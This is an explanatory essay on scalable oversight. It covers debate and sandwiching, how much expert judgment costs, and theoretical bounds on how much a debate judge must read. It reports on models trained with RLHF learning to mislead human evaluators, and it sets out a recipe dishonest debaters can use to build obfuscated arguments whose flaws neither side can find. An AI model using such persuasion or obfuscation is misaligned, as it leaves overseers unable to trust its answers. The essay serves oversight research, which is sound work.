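# Expert bottlenecks in AI debate and sandwiching, and how far these oversight methods can scale

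## What are debate and sandwiching, and what do they need experts for?

Debate and sandwiching both belong to scalable oversight, the area of AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot reliably evaluate unaided. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, or one attacks the other's answer, and a less capable judge decides. Sandwiching is an experimental design for testing supervision methods. Non-experts supervise a model that is more capable than they are, and experts who are more capable than the model score the result. For example, a researcher can have non-experts judge a debate and then ask experts how well the non-experts did.

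Debate and sandwiching aim to get more oversight from limited expert judgment, but they still depend on it. They can run into an expert bottleneck, a limit on oversight that occurs when there are too few expert hours or when no expert can judge the work.

### Where human feedback stops working

Developers shape a language model's behaviour largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. People can train a system this way without being able to do the task themselves, as long as they can recognise good work. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip, which is far easier to judge than to perform.

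Some tasks fail even that test. For example, lay people rating a model's health advice can see that an answer is clear and kind and sounds confident, but they may not know whether the dose is right. Raters who can't tell will reward answers that look right.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared models trained on an ordinary, imperfect reward with models trained on an exact one, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Models trained on the exact reward became correct more often, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell, partly because correct answers with poor explanations left the evaluators unsure. Models trained on the imperfect reward learned to persuade the evaluators. Their approval rose much more, and so did the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong work.

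### A debate, turn by turn

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a zero-sum training game. Two agents, which can be copies of the same model, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then reads the exchange and picks the agent who "said the most useful true thing".

Suppose someone with a swollen knee asks the health model which painkiller to buy. Alice, the first debater, answers paracetamol. Bob answers ibuprofen, because it also reduces swelling, and the judge, who has no medical training, leans towards Bob. Alice points out that this person takes the blood thinner warfarin, and that taking ibuprofen with it can cause serious bleeding. Bob replies that a stomach-protecting tablet would prevent that. Alice answers that the tablet protects only the stomach, so the person could still bleed elsewhere. Bob has no further argument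 that would change the judge's mind, so he concedes.

The moves follow the pattern of Irving and colleagues' example about where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. In both cases the judge may feel quite sure halfway through and be wrong. The debate ends when a debater gives up, however confident the judge felt earlier.

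The full case for paracetamol is a large tree of objections and replies, and the knee debate followed a single branch. That branch is evidence about the whole tree only if the debaters are strong, because a strong Bob would have chosen a better objection if one existed. It also matters that a debater who changes answers midway loses.

Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues support it with an analogy from complexity theory and a toy experiment that involved no people. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. Without the advance commitment, the honest debater won on 74.4%,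 because the liar could adapt the lie during the game. Irving and colleagues gave the debaters more information than the judge rather than more skill, because no system in 2018 could out-argue a person.

Any debate needs some evidence that the debaters can't falsify, such as a pixel in a debate about an image. Two people can't usefully argue about a coin toss that the judge never sees. In the knee debate, a sentence quoted from the warfarin leaflet might serve as that evidence. Bob's failure to dispute the interaction also helps, because he had every reason to dispute it if it were false.

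Most of Irving and colleagues' worries about debate concern the judge. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and they may lack the concepts needed to understand a dispute. A debate also follows one line of argument, whereas many judgments, such as a diagnosis, combine many weak signs. One debater could summarize the evidence and let the other attack any part of it, but Irving and colleagues are confident in this approach only when the considerations combine in a simple way. How judges fail also matters a great deal: "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous."

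Researchers usually test whether the opponent adds anything by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge may question the adviser. Julian Michael, who has worked on such experiments, describes consultancy in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* as a stand-in for RLHF. The adviser has an even chance of arguing for the wrong answer, with no opponent to point that out. Experimenters commonly assign the sides in debate too, although the original proposal lets both agents choose their answers, even the same one.

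### A sandwiching study, step by step

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching in 2021, with health advice as her motivating example. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, had learned from a vast amount of medical text, but by default it continued a prompt much as a random internet user might. Cotra asked how people who understood less about illness than the model could get the best advice it could give, and how they could tell that they had got it.

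Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, worked her proposal out as a research programme. For the health model it would run like this:

1. Researchers choose medical questions on which the model could do better than lay people but does worse than doctors.
2. Doctors supervise one copy of the model with demonstrations and feedback. This copy sets the standard.
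3. Lay participants receive another copy and an oversight technique such as debate. They may not ask a doctor or open a medical textbook.
4. They keep working until they are convinced that the model gives good advice.
5. Only now do the doctors look. They compare the lay-supervised model with the one they supervised themselves.
6. The researchers revise the technique and start again.

Step 5 gives the measurement. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to software. The non-expert is a user who wants a program but cannot fully specify or check it, and the score is again the gap between supervision by non-experts and supervision by experts.

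Cotra did not specify the technique in step 3. Her guesses included training models to explain technical terms or fetch and summarise papers, splitting a problem among many people, and getting better at separating the participants' good judgments from their mistakes.

### The jobs that experts do

| Job | In the health example | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking the ground truth, the answers treated as correct when a method is scored | Doctors settle the right answers or supervise the reference model | Largely ends, apart from spot checks |
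| Confirming that the model lies between non-experts and experts | Doctors and lay people answer the same questions as the model | Ends |
| Judging | Doctors decide debates that lay people cannot follow | Remains |
| Arguing | Doctors play the debaters before a lay judge | Ends, because models argue |
| Training or auditing judges | Doctors' verdicts teach an automatic judge and test it | Remains |

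The last column is a forecast. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using such protocols in production.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes a difficulty in testing debate. Debate is meant for questions that have no other source of truth, since developers who had such a source would train on it directly. But an experiment on those questions could not show whether debate had found the right answer, so experimenters pick questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. Bowman and colleagues did without experts at test time by using exam-style questions with an answer key, although whoever wrote the key had already supplied the expertise.

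A sandwiching experiment needs to check that the model outperforms the non-experts and that the experts outperform the model. Bowman and colleagues had to drop two of their ten participants, who did better unaided than the model did. If doctors, for example, give no better advice than the model, their scores can't be used to judge whether lay supervision succeeded.

Experts came to be used as debaters because language models in 2019 could not yet hold a real debate. Irving and Askell argued that much of the uncertainty was about people, and that experiments on human judgment did not have to wait for better models. They thought debate would make a strong judge stronger and a biased judge more biased, with some threshold of ability in between, and nobody knew which side of that threshold people fall on. They proposed having humans play all the parts, with two specialists arguing before a layperson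 and one of the specialists assigned to lie.

Suitable specialists are hard to find and may be expensive. They may also be poor liars, having spent their careers trying to tell the truth. If so, the honest side wins for a reason that would not carry over to an AI. A few informal attempts at OpenAI, on questions from theoretical computer science, ran into a different problem. In one, even the layperson present believed the liar, because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater never noticed. In a later debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain logic problem, judges could interrupt with questions, and all of them picked the honest side. That question had no proven answer, so the answer counted as correct was the one both specialists believed.

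Later studies used experts who were easier to find. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used skilled human debaters who had read a story that the judge had not. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, half of New York University's debate team took part, and such stories are 5,000 to 8,000 words long. Anyone with time to read the story can be an expert in this sense, which makes the experiment repeatable. The drawback is that the judge lacks only the text and would understand it if allowed to read it, whereas a layperson would struggle to understand a cardiology journal even after reading it.

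Debate still needs human judges in real use, though their workload can be reduced. Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict human verdicts, which people would audit by judging only some of the debates it judged. They thought this model could be less capable than the debaters because judging ought to be easier than debating. The debates are needed only in training, after which the health model can answer without them. Even so, Irving and Askell could not rule out a need for tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions. Michael expects debate to need human feedback on the scale of current RLHF, since models have proved mediocre judges and debaters.

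Good judges don't have to be specialists. Irving and Askell note that expertise often fails to transfer between fields, and that expert political forecasters may do worse than amateurs, so they hoped to find or train "superjudges" who evaluate arguments well on any subject. But where the model far surpasses ordinary people, doctors are the natural candidates to judge medical debates. They would then be supervising a model that knows more than they do, as the lay participants did in the experiment, but no one more expert could score the result.

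### Keeping the doctors out of training

Cotra's proposal requires that training not involve the experts or use any data from them. A commenter said this requirement is what makes the proposal interesting and predicted that many readers would miss it. Cotra agreed and said she should have stressed it more as a major goal.

Step 3 excludes expert help because the lay people supervising the health model represent humanity supervising a system that no human can check. If doctors' ratings were used in this step, a good result would show only that models can learn from doctors, which is already known. Bowman and colleagues also rule out written material from experts, and Cotra did not want researchers to rely on their own knowledge of a field in ways that would not work in another. Medical text in the model's original training data is allowed, because the aim is to draw out knowledge the model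 already has.

The commenter doubted that anyone would manage it soon, and gave an 80% chance that no solution would work across fields without major conceptual progress. Cotra answered that few people had worked on the problem so far, and that nobody knew whether it was pretty easy or very hard. The commenter replied that people had faced a version of it for centuries. If a business owner knows what she wants but not the law, and her lawyer knows the law but not what she wants, she will usually get a worse contract than an owner who knows both. The analogy is good but limited, because the owner cannot set two equally able lawyers against each other on every clause, a thousand times over, and reward whichever exposes the other's mistakes. It would take experiments to find out whether doing this with AIs would be enough.

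Doctors can stay out of training and still do the scoring, because the rule covers what goes into the lay participants' work and the scoring happens after that work has ended. The study needs the score because the participants stop when they are convinced, and they would be just as convinced by bad advice that had fooled them as by good advice, so only someone who can recognise bad advice can tell the two cases apart.

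Scoring does let some expert knowledge into the technique, because the researchers learn a little from the doctors' verdict each time they use it to revise the technique. After enough rounds, the technique may suit these doctors and these questions and little else. Bowman and colleagues therefore aim for techniques that work on the first attempt, before there is any verdict to learn from.

### Too few hours, or nobody able to judge

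Early definitions of scalable oversight focused on the limited time people have to evaluate an AI's work. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined an office-cleaning robot whose owner could judge its work well by looking around for a few hours, but could not do so for every training example. Bowman and colleagues (2022) instead defined the problem as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires.

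Having too few experts is a different problem from having experts who can't judge the answer. If the health model answers 100,000 questions a day and the hospital can spare five doctors, the doctors would judge nearly every case correctly but have time for very few of them. If the model recommends an odd combination of drugs because of a pattern it found in millions of records, a doctor might study the case for a year and still not know whether the advice is good. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the same distinction. It classes mistakes from limited time and attention as tractable, but classes people's poor judgment of hard tasks, even with perfect information and plenty of time, as a fundamental limit.

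Many cases fall between these two. Irving and Askell mention malpractice cases, which require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law, and questions that span too many specialties for any one person. Competent people may also disagree. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that oversight protocols break a hard question into parts and assume that one person can judge each part correctly, even though experts will still disagree about some of the parts.

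Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before its content exceeds expert understanding. They are concerned with AI research, where companies report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. In medicine, either the shortage of reviewers' time or the limits of their understanding could become a problem first.

Remedies for a shortage of expert hours apply each expert verdict to more answers, so they depend on that verdict being right. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests combining a few careful evaluations with many quick approximate ones, and letting the system request a careful one where it would learn most. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the version now spreading, in which a cheaper AI judge does most of the checking. An AI judge that learns from doctors who overrate some treatment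 will overrate it too, in 100,000 answers a day. More doctors would not help if they all learned the same error at medical school.

Debate could in principle ease both problems. If it lets a lay judge decide as well as a doctor, it saves doctors' time, and sandwiching can test this directly. Debate might also help doctors judge what no doctor could judge alone, but sandwiching can only support that by extrapolation. Michael argues that if a protocol raises non-experts to expert level, it should raise experts above that level. Cotra similarly saw no particular reason why tools that had worked in several fields, for people of varying ability, should suddenly fail once a model became slightly better than the best humans. That seems reasonable when the gap is small, but it is much weaker support for trusting the same tools with a model far more capable than doctors.

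Using debate in this second way could even worsen the shortage of expert hours. In OpenAI's quantum computing debate, the transcript could run to 3,000 words, and the organisers allowed 15 to 20 minutes to judge it. A doctor working at that pace would settle three or four questions an hour.

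## How scarce and costly is expert judgment?

AI developers already buy specialist judgment by the hour through data companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which recruit professionals as contractors. Much of the work resembles what experts do in a sandwiching study. Contractors write questions, ideal answers and rubrics (lists of what a good answer must contain), and grade a model's answers against those rubrics.

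*The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), Josh Dzieza's report for The Verge and New York magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 people who train AI models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 published a translation, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Dzieza traces the demand for these workers to AI's success in programming. A computer can check whether a program runs, so models could learn to code by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who can write one.

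### What an hour costs

In October 2026 the top rates recruiters advertised for particular openings included $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. Mercor's average that month was $110 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026), and Mercor gave CBS News a similar figure, $105. In November 2025 Surge AI was offering startup chief executives and venture capital partners up to $1,000 an hour, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*.

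Typical offers are much lower than the top rates in press reports. The table compares those top rates with the median rate that each recruiting platform advertised in the four weeks to 4 December 2026, taken from AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*.

| Field | Top rate in press reports | Lowest and highest platform median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | $400 (civil rights attorneys) | $20 and $141 | 11 |
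| Medicine and nursing | $350 (psychiatry) | $37 and $180 | 15 |
| Software and IT | $120 | $30 and $110 | 18 |

These rates vary too much to be a good measure of scarcity. In a broader category that combines law, medicine and finance, Surge AI's median offer for roles open to US residents is $300 an hour, while a smaller platform, Volga Partners, offers $24. Both recruit in the US, so the jobs probably differ a lot in difficulty and required seniority. Advertised rates also don't show how many hours of work people get.

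### How many experts the data companies have

The companies' own head counts vary even more than the pay. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to Dzieza's report. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) also reports that Mercor pays around 30,000 people by the hour. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claims "more than five million experts in our network" in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026). Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees.

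Mercor's payments suggest that the smallest of these numbers is the useful one. Slashdot reported in November 2025 that the company was paying contractors more than $1.5 million a day. At $105 an hour, that buys about 14,000 hours of work a day, or 100,000 a week. Shared equally, those weekly hours would give 30,000 people a little over three hours each, or five million people about one minute each. Mercor has probably grown since then, but most of the five million must be people who have signed up and are not currently working.

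### The price of 10,000 judgments

In *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023), experts took an average of 13.83 minutes to judge and correct each AI answer, though the answers averaged only about six sentences. The researchers recruited 484 people from 32 fields, all with formal training and at least three years of work experience. The experts wrote questions from their own fields and then judged the answers that AI systems gave. They rated whether each sentence was correct, relevant and supported by the cited source, among other things, and then corrected any errors.

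At that pace, 10,000 judgments would take about 2,305 hours, somewhat more than one person's working year. They would cost about $35,000 at the study's rate of $15 an hour, $254,000 at Mercor's average of $110, and $922,000 at an advertised maximum of $400. Experts who only had to choose the better of two answers would be faster, since much of the work in ExpertQA was correcting answers.

These sums are manageable for a single experiment, but continuous supervision would cost far more. If doctors checked all 100,000 of the health model's daily answers at ExpertQA's pace, they would need about 23,000 hours a day. That would take nearly 2,900 doctors working eight-hour shifts and cost about $2.5 million a day at $110 an hour. The hospital's five spare doctors could check about 170 answers a day.

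### Why a bigger budget does not remove the limit

Paying more won't help when an answer is beyond every living expert. Where experts do exist, their expertise tends to be narrow. ExpertQA avoided this problem because its experts wrote the questions, so every answer went to someone who knew the subject. A deployed model receives questions on all kinds of subjects, and a civil rights attorney may be little help with a tax question.

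Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives some idea of how many specialities AI benchmarks don't yet cover. Only 208 of 923 occupations have at least one task covered by five or more prompts in existing benchmarks. Five of the seven legal occupations meet this standard, but only 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations do. The map probably overstates the gap, because Mercor sells the missing data and the map leaves out private tests and public ones that models have already mastered. But each uncovered occupation still needs its own specialists to settle the right answers, and paying experts more in one field doesn't increase the supply in another.

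Experts also disagree with each other. Malaviya and colleagues rechecked the labels for 60 questions in medicine and 60 in engineering, fields in which they had expertise. They agreed with the original expert more than 85% of the time on most of the properties rated, but disagreements accumulate over a whole answer. If two experts agree on each sentence with probability 0.85, and disagreements are independent, about 61% of average-length answers (5.79 sentences) would contain at least one disputed sentence (1 − 0.85^5.79). The true share may be lower, because disputes probably cluster in the hard answers. It could also be higher, because the researchers were checking existing labels, and two experts who judged separately might agree less often.

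Individual experts were also often unsure. They marked only a little over half of the sentences as definitely correct, and Malaviya and colleagues suggest that accuracy may be hard to judge confidently in a short time. A second opinion on every answer would double the cost of the 10,000 judgments. When the two opinions differ, a third adds to the cost, and the majority may still be wrong.

Harder tasks take much longer than 14 minutes. Some contractors now write problems meant to be too hard for the model to solve, and writing them gets more difficult as models improve. One retail specialist Dzieza interviewed initially had 8 hours per task, but managers cut the limit to 5 hours and later to 3.5. Even at 3.5 hours each, 10,000 such tasks would take 35,000 hours and cost $3.85 million at Mercor's average rate.

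The retail specialist coped by asking Copilot and ChatGPT how to change a question so that the chatbots couldn't answer it, although the data companies strictly forbid contractors to use AI. A developer who pays for human judgment may thus receive some of it from a chatbot, which would be particularly damaging when experts score a sandwiching study. Another contractor turned off the timer while reading instructions and kept working unpaid after going over the limit, so recorded hours may understate how long expert work takes.

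Model output can also grow much faster than the supply of reviewers. Foody told Advisor Perspectives that Mercor plans to expand its contractor base "by many orders of magnitude". Even a hundredfold increase would mean finding, vetting and training enough people to reach three million working contractors, while a developer can get a hundred times as many answers from a model by running more copies of it. This argument rests on arithmetic rather than a measured trend, and it assumes that each expert verdict covers a fixed number of answers, which better methods could change.

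### How much deployed agents rely on human evaluation

Companies that deploy AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, also need human judgment. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in production or pilot use, and separately interviewed 20 teams. In the survey, 74% of respondents said people check their agent's outputs, while 52% used an AI judge and 42% used rule-based checks.

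The 74% figure is less reliable than it seems. Only 31 respondents answered the question, so it represents about 23 systems. Respondents could select several methods, so the figure measures how many use human evaluation but not how heavily they depend on it. The human evaluators included operators and ordinary users as well as domain experts. The survey closed in October 2025, so it describes agents built on models that are now more than a year old.

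In the interviews, every team that used an AI judge also had people review some of the outputs. Seven of the 20 teams relied on expert review because their tests did not yet cover enough of the agent's work, and in regulated fields it could take months to collect and label the data for such tests. One team's agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers. The team learns of some mistakes only when they cause a financial loss or delay a patient's approval, so it can't wait for the results to check whether the agent was right.

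Expert checking also limits how much time an agent can save. Some of the teams told Pan and colleagues that their agents outperform people tenfold on tasks that take the agent minutes. Most of that gain would disappear if an expert had to redo the task to check the result, so it depends on checking being much quicker than doing the task.

### Are experts plentiful at the right price?

One could reply that there is no real shortage, and that anyone who pays the market rate can find experts. The contractors' accounts support this. Katya, a former marketing writer, told Dzieza that everyone dropped what they were doing when a new batch of tasks arrived and raced to finish as many as possible before they ran out. She later joined a project nearly identical to one she had worked on before, but with harder tasks and pay that was $8 an hour lower. Almost all the Mercor workers interviewed said that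 pay fell and deadlines tightened as projects went on, which employers usually can't impose when they are short of workers.

The wider job market also helps the data companies, because many educated people are looking for work and some of them will train AI. Handshake, a job site for people early in their careers, had over 16% fewer postings in August 2025 than a year earlier, while applications per job rose by 26%.

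But many of the people in these accounts are writers or have worked in television, fields that have already lost some jobs to AI. Their situation is weak evidence about radiologists, who have other work. EconoTimes describes a radiologist who does data work alongside medical work and earns about as much in an hour as another contractor earns in a week. General writers can be in surplus while specialist doctors are scarce, and an average rate of $110 an hour would not show either.

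Oversight research can mostly afford expert judgment. A sandwiching study in which experts judged 500 answers at ExpertQA's pace would need about 115 hours of their time. That would cost less than $13,000 at $110 an hour, or about $46,000 at $400. Finding the right specialists and getting them to agree would probably be harder than paying them.

The optimist's claim that only the largest training runs need enough experts to be limited by the supply is less convincing. Fourteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used off-the-shelf models with no further training, yet many of them still needed experts to evaluate the results. Foody reports that demand is spreading from the leading AI developers to large technology companies, developers of open models and the Fortune 500. According to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, Mercor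 also plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to win Chinese AI developers as clients.

Foody has an obvious interest in describing demand as broad and growing. But he is right that professional work depends on how a particular company does things as well as on general knowledge of the job. An insurer's own staff are likely to be the best judges of whether an agent followed the company's internal rules. Higher pay on a recruiting platform won't increase their number, and checking the agent takes time from their other work.

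Large-scale debate training could still put the heaviest demand on experts. Irving and Askell thought it might need tens of millions of short human interactions. If ten million of these were debates that each took a specialist 15 minutes to judge, the judging would take 2.5 million hours and cost $275 million at $110 an hour. A leading developer could afford that, but the work would use all the hours Mercor appears to have been buying in late 2025, across all professions, for about 25 weeks.

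## How few human judgments can settle a debate in theory?

The last estimate, 2.5 million hours, assumes that a specialist reads every debate from start to finish. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory or communication a problem requires, shows that in theory the judge has to read very little. Most of the difficulty is in what the debaters must be able to do.

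### Human judgment as an oracle

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats a hard task as a long list of instructions, some of which call for human judgment. One example is a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to find the studies, drop any with a clear methodological flaw, keep only randomised trials that measured exam performance after at least six weeks, and run the statistics. Software can do much of this, but a person has to judge whether a flaw is clear. The theory represents that person as an oracle, a source of answers that anyone can consult with some effort but whose workings nobody can inspect.

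A real person has to answer only when the judge consults the oracle. A debater that consults it predicts the person's answer from what it learned in training. A task that involves a million human judgments can therefore take little human time to oversee, if the judge asks for just a few of them.

The black box is also the reason for having two debaters. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier checks the work of a single, much stronger prover by questioning it. This requires a precise mathematical description of the task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems about interactive proofs are false once the task includes calls to a black box. Adding a second debater who gains by exposing the first makes efficient checking possible again.

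### One step in a billion

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues measure how much a judge must read to settle a debate. They consider a yes-or-no question whose answer depends on an input of *n* bits. One debater argues for yes and the other for no, and they take turns writing. The judge then reads selected bits of the input and the transcript, choosing each one based on those already read. Debate query complexity is the fewest bits the judge can read and still always reach the right answer, provided the honest debater plays well, whatever the dishonest one does. It counts only the bits the judge reads, so the transcript can be very long.

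The main technique is cross-examination. Suppose the answer comes from a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that each take two bits and produce one. Alice argues for "no" and Bob for "yes".

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate in the circuit.
2. Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs. If Alice's own final gate shows "yes", he can name that one.
3. The judge reads the gate's number, then Alice's value for the gate and the values of its two inputs.
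4. Bob wins if the gate is wrong, or if it is the final gate and shows "yes". Otherwise Alice wins.

If the right answer is "no", Alice can fill in every gate correctly, and Bob has no error to point out. If the right answer is "yes", Alice must either show "yes" at the final gate or get some gate wrong, because correct gates with the correct input always produce the correct output. She can't misreport the input, since the judge can read it directly.

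If the circuit has *s* gates, identifying the gate Bob means takes log₂(*s*) bits. The gate's output adds one bit and its inputs add two, so the total is log₂(*s*) + 3. A circuit with 2³⁰ gates, a little over a billion, therefore requires 30 + 3 = 33 bits, and doubling the number of gates adds one more.

No protocol can go much lower. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the ones before, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different positions in the input across all possible debates. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge must be able to reach every one, which requires reading at least log₂(*n*) bits. For an input of a million bits, the minimum is about 20 bits. Letting the judge choose at random lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

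*Debate is efficient with your time* gives "around 20 queries" for a million-bit input, however complex the problem, but this is the lower bound. The upper bound also depends on the size of the circuit. If *n* is the input length, the judge would read up to about 43 bits for a circuit with *n*² gates and about 63 for one with *n*³, which are still very small numbers.

The general theorem covers a very large class of problems, PSPACE/poly. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows as a polynomial in the input's length, *n*, however long the computation takes. The "/poly" adds a crib sheet of polynomial length, the same one for every input of a given length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that these are exactly the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n*.

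The original debate proposal showed that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, but its judge has to work through the whole transcript. The new proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own work. Alice writes out each step the judge would take in evaluating the debate, Bob points to one, and the judge checks only that step. The judge therefore needs to read very little to settle any problem that debate can settle efficiently.

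### Why 33 bits is not 33 minutes

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, that everyone knows the circuit in advance, and that the judge never misreads a gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list these departures from the assumptions as open problems: debaters with limited computing power, a judge such as a language model whose workings the debaters can't exploit, and questions that depend on human values.

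The biggest assumption is that the judge can assess the disputed step. Thirty of the 33 bits are an address, which software could follow instantly. The other three describe a logic gate, and anyone with a table of the gate's correct outputs could check it in seconds.

If the step to be checked were the claim that a particular caffeine trial has a clear methodological flaw, instead of a gate, it would be no harder to find. But checking it might take a statistician all morning, and a lay person might never manage it. Total human time is the number of steps checked multiplied by the time each one takes, and the theory limits only the number of steps.

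One could try to split the statistician's morning of work into smaller pieces. In theory, this asks little more of the judge, since doubling the length of an argument adds only one bit to what the judge must check. But somebody has to find pieces that a lay person can assess, and no theorem guarantees that such pieces exist.

People also make mistakes, even on small steps. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a reviewer who checks a single AI's claim piece by piece, accepts it once enough checks pass, and rejects it as soon as one fails. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to get through, but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the reviewer carries out each check correctly 95% of the time and the AI always answers adequately, the model guarantees only a 77% chance of accepting a true claim after five checks, and 36%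 after twenty. In the model, the reliability of each check depends on the reviewer's effort and expertise and on how demanding the check is, while fatigue limits the number of checks.

Even a small step can be hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Cross-examination sends the judge only one step, so there are fewer chances for error, but a mistake on that step decides the whole debate.

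### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In cross-examination, Bob has to find the bad gate. If there are a billion gates, he can recompute them all. But the original hope was that debate would work even when the full argument for an answer might be exponentially large, because the debaters would examine only the branch that mattered. This works only if Bob knows which branch contains the mistake.

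In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called these obfuscated arguments. The finding came from debates they ran between people, many of them about physics problems.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number designed to be hard to factor. An honest debater can show that the number has factors with a quick test that doesn't need to find them. The dishonest debater replies that there is no prime factor below some number X, and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one could factor the number by repeatedly narrowing the range. So the honest debater has to guess which claim is false, the dishonest debater splits the chosen range in two, and almost every range that comes up contains no factors.

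Barnes and Christiano doubted that the primality example would defeat debate, since the honest side could explain to the judge that a mistake in the primality test would be much easier to find than a factor. They worried more about the dishonest physics arguments, which didn't look different from honest ones. They thought they could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

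The dishonest debater can follow a fairly general recipe. They pick a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The subclaim should also be useful to assume and sound like something an honest debater would say. Then they repeat the process. If ten such subclaims were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be less than one in a thousand. After ten, the debater has probably collected several false premises, but no one, including the debater, knows which ones.

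Honest arguments can be long and fragile too. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments, which already had about 30 points with less than half of the argument expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a final step to favour the honest side. If an argument depends on 30 independent steps and each has a 99% chance of holding, the whole argument has a 74% chance of holding. At 96% a step, that chance falls to 29%. The two cases look much the same to the judge, who sees a complicated argument that one debater calls sound and the other insists has a mistake in it somewhere.

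Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking random parts of it would probably reveal a flaw if the argument were wrong. This requires the argument to be small, or to be one that only many flaws could invalidate. Much of what experts know doesn't meet this requirement. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert can be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write down, in any reasonable time, an argument for it that a lay person could verify step by step. For example, a doctor's confidence may rest on having seen thousands of patients, and there may be no short argument that conveys it.

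The same project had developed a practical form of cross-examination for a different problem, debaters exploiting ambiguous words. The organisers save a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy has no information about which part of the debate has since been disputed, so it can't change what it meant to suit the argument. This makes ambiguity much harder to exploit, but it doesn't help anyone find a flaw that neither debater can see.

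### Writing the whole argument out

Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, avoids obfuscated arguments by having one debater, Alice, write out her entire reasoning in steps that a person could check. The other debater, Bob, goes through it and objects to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge consults people about that step alone. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because both the judge and the honest debater need only modest resources. The honest debater can win with little more work than doing the task openly, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

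The motivating example is a long contract drafted by an AI. A misplaced comma in a contract or a law can cost millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, but paying lawyers to read the entire document for a single training label would be far too expensive. With this protocol, a human rater reads the same small number of sentences however long the contract is.

The protocol allows for disagreement among human raters. In the caffeine review, suppose Alice leaves out a study and claims that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

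The number of human answers required does not grow with the length of the task, but it does grow with the square of *K*, which measures how far a small shift in people's answers can move the final result. "A constant number of human judgments" therefore means a number that doesn't depend on task length, which is not necessarily small enough for a practical budget. With the constants printed in the protocol, the judge would collect millions of human answers about the disputed step even when *K* is 1. Those constants come from a proof and are not a recommendation, and a machine-checked version of the proof uses different ones.

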